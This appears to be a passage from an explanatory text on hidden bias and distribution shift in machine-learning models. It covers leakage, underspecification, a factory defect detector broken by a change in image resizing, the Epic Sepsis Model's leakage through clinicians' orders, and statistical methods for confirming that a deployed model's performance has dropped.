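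Their definition of leakage includes test data from the wrong population, and one of their examples is the pneumonia research by Zech and colleagues. Many hidden biases count as leakage under this definition. The narrower sense is more useful to a team looking for the cause of a failure, because the team can often repair a leaky split with data it already has. But if all its photographs come from one plant, no new split will show how the model performs at another.

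### Splitting by group

Splitting the data by group prevents leakage between related cases, because all the cases from one bearing, patient or other unit go into either the training set or the test set. The right group depends on how people will use the model. A model that will monitor replacement bearings in a machine it was trained on needs a test on new bearings, while one that will monitor new machines needs a test on new machines, which is harder to pass.

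Factories often don't record which bearing was in place when a sensor took a measurement. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor instead, since each sensor usually sits close to one bearing. But sensors also pick up vibrations from neighbouring bearings, so splitting by groups of nearby sensors or by whole machines is safer.

Group-wise splitting helps only if the team knows which grouping matters. Kapoor and Narayanan note that researchers often do not know how their cases depend on one another. Splitting by group also fails if the cue follows the same pattern in all the groups. Vieira and colleagues give the example of electrical interference that is present in every faulty recording and absent from every healthy one. Even if each bearing were on only one side of the split, a model could pass the test by detecting the interference.

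### Do better test scores carry over to new data?

However, a test score that is too high may still rank models correctly, and if it does, it is sensible to choose the model with the best score. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on familiar data and on data from a different distribution. The two accuracies rose together across several kinds of task, including ones that used everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. The pattern held across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

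Models that score higher on familiar data also tend to score higher on unfamiliar data. If their gains in accuracy came mainly from harmful shortcuts, we would expect the models with the highest scores on familiar data to do worst elsewhere. Many researchers have therefore taken the trend as a sign that such shortcuts are rare in practice.

The line has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets in which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. The pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues show a similar reversal, but the researchers had changed the training data, whereas the rising line mostly compares different models for the same task. Even when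 the line rises, every model on it can be much less accurate on new data.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

A more basic objection is that accuracy on new data is an average. Suppose a team replaces its model with one that, at a new hospital, is 2 percentage points less accurate for 77% of patients and 20 points more accurate for the other 23%. Overall accuracy rises by about 3 points, although the new model is worse for most patients.

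In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such hidden reversals in standard datasets. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to detect any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on images from the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86, on a scale from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line).

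The researchers then searched for a subset of the new images on which the line would fall. Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of model $i$ on familiar data, and let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies new image $j$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Trying every subset is impossible, so their method, OODSelect, gives each image a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Model $i$ then has a weighted accuracy on the new images of

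$$b_i = \frac{\sum_j s_j Z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\text{corr}(a, b) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term pushes down the correlation, which is computed after a standard rescaling of both accuracies. The second keeps the subset close to a chosen size $S$, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly. The researchers chose the images using some models and measured the final correlation using others, so the result could not simply reflect quirks of the models used in the search.

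They found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the new collection, on which the correlation was −0.60. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and 6% of a set of sketches.

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so using fewer images does not by itself reverse it. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero rather than negative. This weakens a more plausible explanation, that the reversal comes from wrong labels, which better models may disagree with more often. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used to choose the images had a different kind of architecture from the models tested on them.

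The figure of 77% may overstate how many images show the reversal. Accuracy on a subset is also an average, so a smaller group of images with a strong reversal can make the correlation negative for a much larger set in which most images show none. A correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how many percentage points accuracy falls. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, states the result more strongly in Jarvis's MIT article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations support only the weaker claim that models with higher average scores tended to do worse on subsets of roughly that size. One version of the paper says the rising line is "often" a product of averaging, while Salaudeen and colleagues write in the conference abstract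 only that it "can be".

The method also does not show what the images in a subset have in common. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the subset had a label for less common conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, compared with 61% of the whole collection. That difference is real but too small to define the subset. A team would still have to find a group of cases with a recognisable feature in common before it could tell doctors which patients were at risk.

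Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, did not show the reversal when used without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as evidence that such models avoid shortcuts, because the supposedly familiar images may have been new to the models, or the models may have seen both sets of images before.

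### Equal scores, different models

The background model scores higher on the factory's test set, but on other test sets the two models could score the same. Suppose every defective part had been on the dark table, every good part on the light conveyor, and every scratch easy to see. Both models would score 100%, so the manufacturer would have no reason to prefer either, even though the background model would find none of the defects at the new plant and the other model would find them all.

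D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They contrast this with cases where a shortcut improves the test score. In those cases, one would expect retraining to produce the same fault each time. When training is underspecified, arbitrary choices in training can decide whether the model works in use.

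One of their experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Among 50 models, a standard deviation of 2.4 points would normally put the best about ten points above the worst. A model's result on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its result on the pixelated pictures.

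Heavy pixelation is an extreme and artificial change, and the effect was smaller elsewhere. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points. The researchers also found differences under a more realistic change. Ten models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, again identical except for the seed, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test set. The camera test had only 287 images, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be due to chance under a statistical test that allowed for the small sample ($p = 0.007$).

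This is compatible with the rising line that Miller and colleagues found. They compared models of widely different accuracy, so a model with a much higher test score will often be better elsewhere too. But developers often have to choose among models with nearly equal test scores, and then the score is little help in predicting which will do better elsewhere.

Later research has narrowed the problem to particular conditions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between training runs from chance differences caused by which cases are in the test set. For standard ImageNet training, the real differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 percentage points on data from the training distribution. So most of the small spread between runs on an ordinary test is noise, and picking the top run gains almost nothing. The paper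 identifies two exceptions. One is unstable training, as with a large language model whose test accuracy could vary by more than 15% between runs. The other is test data from a different distribution than the training data, as deployment data often is.

In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between random seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models with similar validation scores can differ noticeably in test performance, even after developers have tried to correct them for shortcuts.

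One response is to train with many seeds and keep the model that does best on a harder test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines whether that advantage carries over to a second test set. It measures certified robustness, the share of cases in which one can prove that small changes to the input will not alter the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on the second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For Mars Frost, another image dataset, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so the best seed on the first set could easily be average on the second.

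## What happened when such models were put to work in factories and hospitals?

Photographs of real defects are scarce and commercially sensitive, so much of the research on factory inspection uses pictures taken in laboratories. The factory experiment described first only simulates deployment. In the hospital case, hundreds of American hospitals actually installed a model to predict sepsis, and outside researchers then found that it did much worse than its developer had reported.

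### A defect detector that responded to noise

Defects are rare and varied, so many inspection systems train only on pictures of good products and flag anything that looks unusual. Engineers call this anomaly detection. MVTec-AD, a standard image collection for testing such systems, has 15 product categories, each with a training set of good products and a test set of good and defective ones.

Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind, called D2Neighbors. It stores $N$ training pictures $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and compares each new picture $x$ with all of them. A picture here is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 224 × 224 pixels. The distance $d_j$ to stored picture $j$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The anomaly score is

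$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma d_j}\right)$$

This is a soft version of the smallest distance. The stored pictures most like $x$ dominate the sum, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. The system reports a defect when the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers kept the five categories in which this worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value and equals 1 for a perfect detector. D2Neighbors averaged 0.92 and missed 4% of the defects.

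A heatmap (a picture of which parts of an input contributed most to the output) showed that most of each score came from the defect itself. But a noticeable part came from the background, where nothing was wrong. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the researchers rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$, ranging from broad gradients to pixel-by-pixel flicker. These patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, so the squared distance splits exactly into one term for each:

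$$\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k \cdot (x-u_j)\big)^2$$

Rewriting the picture this way leaves the score unchanged and shows how much of the score comes from each level of detail. The unexplained background contributions came mostly from the highest frequencies, which represent the finest detail.

This made the researchers suspect that the detector would be sensitive to how the software shrinks the photographs. They had first used nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the ones between them, leaving jagged, noisy detail. For the simulated deployment, they switched to a method with antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between pixels. The pictures improved, but F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

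An example with invented numbers shows how cleaner pictures can hide defects. Suppose a product's score is the squared distance between its picture and a stored one, and fine noise adds 60 to that score, half from each picture. Ordinary variation between good products adds 20, and a faint defect adds another 30. A good product then scores about 80 and a faintly defective one about 110, so a threshold of 95 separates them. If antialiasing removes the noise from new pictures but not from the stored ones, the scores fall to 50 and 80, and the defective product passes. Lowering the threshold to 65 would fix this example, but factory staff who saw only sharper-looking results and fewer alarms would have little reason to change it.

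The way the detector adds up differences also matters. Suppose noise changes all 150,528 numbers by 0.1, while a defect changes 1,500 of them by 1. If the detector adds absolute differences, the noise contributes ten times as much as the defect (15,053 against 1,500). With squares, the two contribute about equally, and with fourth powers the noise contributes 1% as much as the defect. The F1 scores follow this order, but even the detector that used fourth powers lost 8 points, so the example simplifies what happens with real pictures.

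| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old resizing, with blur | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | – | – |
| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | – | – |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector than D2Neighbors, compares patches of a picture using features from a pre-trained neural network. Its performance also dropped, but by less.

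The last two columns show the researchers' remedy, blurring every picture slightly before the detector processes it. Blurring removes the fine detail under both resizing methods, so switching between them hardly matters. It did not lower average performance in these five categories, though it might for a product whose defects are hairline cracks.

Within the experiment, the cause is well established. The errors appeared when the researchers changed only the resizing, and mostly went away when they then removed the fine detail. How often this happens in real factories is unknown. The researchers already knew from their analysis where the detector was weak when they chose the change, and they tested it on only a third of the categories.

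As with the foundation models, they blame the design more than the data. A network trained on labelled examples can learn that fine noise does not help separate good products from defective ones, whereas D2Neighbors counts every difference. The ordinary test did not reveal the problem because its pictures had been resized in the same way as the training pictures.

The change in resizing method is a training-serving skew, and engineers would catch it by running the original test photographs through the live system. But a new camera could remove the same fine noise without any change to the software. The detector would then still classify the old photographs correctly but miss defects on the line.

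### Benchmarks and production lines

The defects in MVTec-AD are real damage, but people made them on purpose in a laboratory. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), who work at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested the field's leading detectors on other products, including ones with defects from production. Research groups now compete for AUROCs above 0.999 on MVTec-AD, with models such as GLASS. On VAD, a set of 5,000 pictures of one product with more than 20 types of production defect, GLASS scored 0.792.

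AUROC also doesn't account for how much worse a missed defect is than a false alarm, so Baitieva and colleagues added a measure that industry uses. They set the threshold so that the detector misses 2% of defective parts, then count the share of good parts it passes, because people have to inspect the rest. On VAD, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.880, but passed only 16.5% of good parts, so a factory using it at that setting would have to recheck five out of every six.

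The table gives the best result from any of the eight detectors on each dataset. Logical defects are mistakes such as a missing component, as opposed to surface damage.

| Dataset | Origin of defects | Logical defects | Best AUROC | Most good parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPDD | Production | No | 0.968 | 82.8% |
| BTAD | Production | No | 0.955 | 71.5% |
| VisA | Laboratory | No | 0.950 | 67.4% |
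| SensumSODF | Production | No | 0.955 | 54.7% |
| VIADUCT (12 categories) | Production | Yes | 0.865 | 53.5% |
| Real-IAD (8 harder categories) | Laboratory | No | 0.932 | 46.3% |
| LOCO | Laboratory | Yes | 0.843 | 30.4% |
| VAD | Production | Yes | 0.880 | 27.6% |

Whether the defects came from a laboratory or from production does not explain these results very well. Detectors did better on two of the production datasets than on any laboratory dataset. The two datasets with the worst results, one from a laboratory and one from production, both contain logical defects. These are harder to detect because the detector has to identify that something normal is missing, which requires some information about how the whole product should look.

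Baitieva and colleagues also describe habits that inflate published scores. Some research groups decide when to stop training by looking at the test set, or report the best result from any point in training. Others crop the pictures to the centre, which removes false alarms near the edges but would also remove any defect there.

These low scores show that a nearly perfect score on MVTec-AD poorly predicts how well a detector will do on a different product, even before anything changes at the factory. They are not direct evidence of hidden bias. The researchers trained each detector afresh on each product, so the low scores do not come from moving a finished model to a new place.

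### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. More than half of American hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems, which released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. It is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

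Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* in 2021. External validation means testing a model on data from a place, time or device that supplied none of its training data. The team examined 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

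At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis (1,709 patients). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list three things that "may have contributed" to the gap between Epic's figures and later ones. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, Epic had tested it against non-clinical outcome labels, and it did not generalise well to other hospitals.

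Karandeep Singh, one of the 2021 researchers, explains how Epic labelled sepsis cases in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, although billing practices vary. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh says Epic trained the model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

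If doctors order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, the order predicts the label very well, but an alarm that follows it gives them no new information. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this leakage. Like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, the cue is present at every hospital, so testing the model at another hospital might not expose the problem.

### Scores before and after the doctors acted

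Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for the leak without access to Epic's development data. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and used each patient's highest score in three analyses with progressively stricter limits on which scores counted. The last limit excluded all scores after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since such orders suggest that somebody already suspected sepsis.

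| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row describes the same model at the same hospital. The first row alone would make the model look excellent, but the third shows that it was no better than guessing in the period when a warning would have been most useful. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, an order came before the patient met the criteria.

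Part of the last drop occurred because less is known about a patient earlier in a stay, so any model will do worse. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so perhaps three-fifths of that drop would have happened anyway. The rest is what one would expect if Epic's model had relied on doctors' decisions.

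It is therefore well established that the first version could not identify sepsis at this hospital before doctors acted. Kamran and colleagues only hypothesize that antibiotic orders were the reason. A direct test would be to retrain the model without antibiotics among its inputs and compare the two versions.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It called the researchers' set-up "hypothetical" and said they had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It said they had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it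 would probably have found the 183 whom doctors might have missed.

The researchers had also criticised the secrecy around the model. Epic responded in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that hospital administrators can see the full formula and its inputs.

The point about thresholds is weak. Michigan had adopted a threshold of six, which was within the range of five to eight that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients with sepsis than the 67% it already missed. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so no threshold could have raised the 0.63. The point about the 183 patients is stronger, since finding even a few overlooked cases of sepsis may be worth a lot of checking. Whether it is worth checking 38 patients for each case depends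 on how many staff a hospital has.

Epic had a better argument about how sepsis is defined. Singh told Malcom that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Later evidence supports this. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study by Cull and colleagues in which the first version scored 0.83, the top of Epic's own range, when diagnostic codes defined sepsis.

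The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies of the first version, one of which covered nine hospitals, and reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65. The index of heterogeneity is 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between the results. The nine-hospital study, which Michigan Medicine describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, analyzed more than 800,000 patient encounters to find reasons for the variation. Wong and colleagues cite it as evidence that the model's performance depends on how complex a hospital's patients are and how common sepsis is among them.

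### The second version

Epic started work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that customers received the new model in August 2022, though Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The new model combines many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. The company said Sepsis-3, which was published in 2016, did not exist when it developed the first model, which was released in 2018.

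Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
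| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Differences in patients don't fully explain the different thresholds, because each site had retrained the model and a score of 30 might not correspond to the same risk at two sites.

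Differences among the patients probably explain much of the variation in AUROC. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients tend to have more complicated illnesses and more often develop sepsis during their stay. Earlier research had found sepsis that develops in the hospital harder to predict. The old model, which ran silently on the same patients, varied even more, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The same model could therefore score very well or very poorly depending on the hospital, without hidden bias causing the difference.

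The reported accuracy has two weak points. First, Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Second, doctors could see the new model's alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those orders could have made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new model replaced the old one.

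The leak appears to be much smaller in the second version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROCs fell by no more than 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They found no drop under the Sepsis-3 definition when they counted only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so this restriction may have changed which patients they were comparing.

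### How much the method of evaluation matters

Dutta and colleagues also evaluated the same scores, for the same 198,494 encounters, against three common definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under the definition American health authorities use for surveillance, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under the definition hospitals use for quality reports. This range is nearly as wide as the one across Wong and colleagues' four health systems, although only the definition of sepsis changed here.

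The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. In 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so it is easy to rank a seriously ill patient above one of them. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases, the AUROC was only 0.75. The overall AUROC was higher, at 0.89, because it included many easy comparisons between groups, as with the pooled chest X-rays. The overall figure is not wrong in this case, but a doctor on a ward should not expect the model to perform that well.

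The largest effect comes from how researchers count repeated scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using the second version of the model without local retraining. The researchers first gave each patient a single score, as most medical studies do. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86.

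For every hour of every stay, they then took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24.

Tuttle and colleagues give two reasons why the first method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alarms that came more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis. It also gives patients without sepsis little time to set off a false alarm, because half of them left within 4.7 hours, while half of those with sepsis stayed longer than 6.8 days. The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences, since alerts arrive one at a time.

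The 0.62 may be unusually low. For individual predictions, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both studies used retrained models, which may explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. Because most cases of sepsis begin early in a stay, pooling all the hours instead could raise a model's AUROC just because it can tell new arrivals from patients who have been there for days.

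Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had blocked later alerts that would have been useful.

A better AUROC does not guarantee that fewer patients die. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests fewer deaths, also by Cull and colleagues. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from the first version. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the model had helped nobody. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations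 with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

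## How can a team tell that the failure is real?

An investigation usually starts with a complaint or an odd figure, such as a returned part that should have failed inspection or a month with unusually few alarms. Neither proves that the model has a hidden bias, because the cause may be chance or a fault in the software around the model. A team can check this in four steps: get correct answers for recent cases, test whether the drop in performance is larger than chance would explain, rule out faults in the live system, and run one fixed copy of the model on old and new data.

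### Correct answers for recent cases

Complaints are a poor sample, because people report mistakes far more often than correct answers. Forty returned parts show that the model makes mistakes, but not how often. To estimate that, the team needs a random sample of recent cases, labelled by the same rules as the original test set. A change in the rules alone can change the score, as the competing definitions of sepsis did for Epic's second model. To check that the labelling is consistent, the team can mix some old test cases into the new batch and see whether the labellers, who don't know which are which, reproduce the old labels.

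The team also has to choose a measure that fits the complaint. The background model's accuracy rose at the new plant, so a test for a drop in accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Measuring sensitivity instead requires labelled defects, and a random sample of 1,000 parts from that plant would contain only about 20.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

Suppose the team labels $n$ random cases from an old period and $n$ from a recent one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the model's true accuracies in the two periods. A standard approximation for the number of cases needed per period is

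$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real change. At 5% significance and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

Now suppose that accuracy falls from 95% to 70% in one slice (a subset of cases with something in common, such as one camera) that holds 5% of all cases. Elsewhere it stays at 95%. Overall accuracy is then $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.70 = 93.75\%$, and the team needs

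$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0586)}{0.0125^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

labelled cases per period. If it already knows which slice to examine, it needs far fewer:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.21)}{0.25^2} \approx 33$$

The approximation is rough at that size, since 33 old cases would contain only one or two errors. A common correction raises the required number to about 40. That is still far fewer cases than a test on all cases would need, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the drop, and averaging over all cases shrinks a drop of 25 points to 1.25.

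A team that picks a slice because the model seemed to do badly on its cases has to run the test on fresh cases from that slice. Otherwise, the result will be partly due to chance, because the same cases were used to choose the slice and to test it.

The calculation also assumes a single test. If a team tests every week and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a method that allows continuous checking. It computes an upper bound on the old error rate and, as labels arrive, a lower bound on the current one that holds at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance chosen in advance.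 The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a set limit, however long the monitoring lasts.

This protection makes the test less sensitive. In one simulation, the upper bound from 1,000 old cases was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. An overall accuracy drop of 1.25 points would be well within that tolerance, even if it came from a severe drop in one slice.

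### Faults in the live system

While the team waits for labels, it can send the original test cases through the whole live system. This catches a swapped colour channel, but it can miss a fault in information that the live system looks up for each request, such as a user's history.

*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a fault of this kind that Google found in its Play app store, where a model ranked the apps shown on the homepage. Engineers compared the training data with the live system's logs from the same day, so that ordinary changes over time could not explain a difference. A few input features were always present in the training data and always missing from the logs. The model had learned to use information that it did not receive in the live system, though a held-out test set drawn from the training data would have contained it.

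Comparing the logs had shown that the inputs differed, but not how much the difference mattered. The engineers then measured its effect with an A/B test, which shows different versions of a system to different users at the same time. Removing the skew raised the app install rate on the store's main landing page by 2%.

Some faults affect only a fraction of requests. In August 2025, users of the language model Claude began to complain about worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It eventually traced them to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, about 0.8% of them at first. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.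 Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the drop, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The formula above suggests that the early stage would have been hard to detect from an average. If a model is normally right 95% of the time, a team would need about 13,800 labelled cases per period to detect the drop, even if every answer in the affected 0.8% were wrong.

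Similar complaints in 2026 had a different source. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to its products and says the system serving the model was unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms varied widely because the changes reached different users at different times.

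### One fixed model on old and new data

Many companies retrain their models often, and Google Play does so daily. This month's live results and last year's test score may therefore come from different models. To avoid this, the team freezes one version of the model, along with its input processing and decision threshold, and scores that version on both the old test set and the recent labelled cases.

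| Score on old data | Score on recent data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Low | The data or the labelling rules differ |
| As before | High, though live answers were bad | The live system alters the inputs or runs another model |
| Lower than before | Any | The model file, the software or the scoring has changed |

The team has to prepare the recent cases from raw files. If it reuses inputs that faulty live software has already altered, the fixed model will fail on them too, and the team will wrongly blame the training data.

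If the model's score stays about the same on old data but drops on recent data by more than chance would explain, the failure is real and the software did not cause it. Labelled cases from the first weeks of deployment can then help show whether conditions changed later or the model never worked in deployment.

### When correct answers come late or never

In medicine, the correct label for a prediction may not be known until later. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, study a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. Its users have to wait two weeks to learn which patients survived. Other labels require an expert's time, which may be too expensive for thousands of cases.

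Sometimes the model's own decision prevents the team from learning whether it was right. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such outcomes learns only about people whom somebody had already judged suitable, so its predictions apply more narrowly than its users think.

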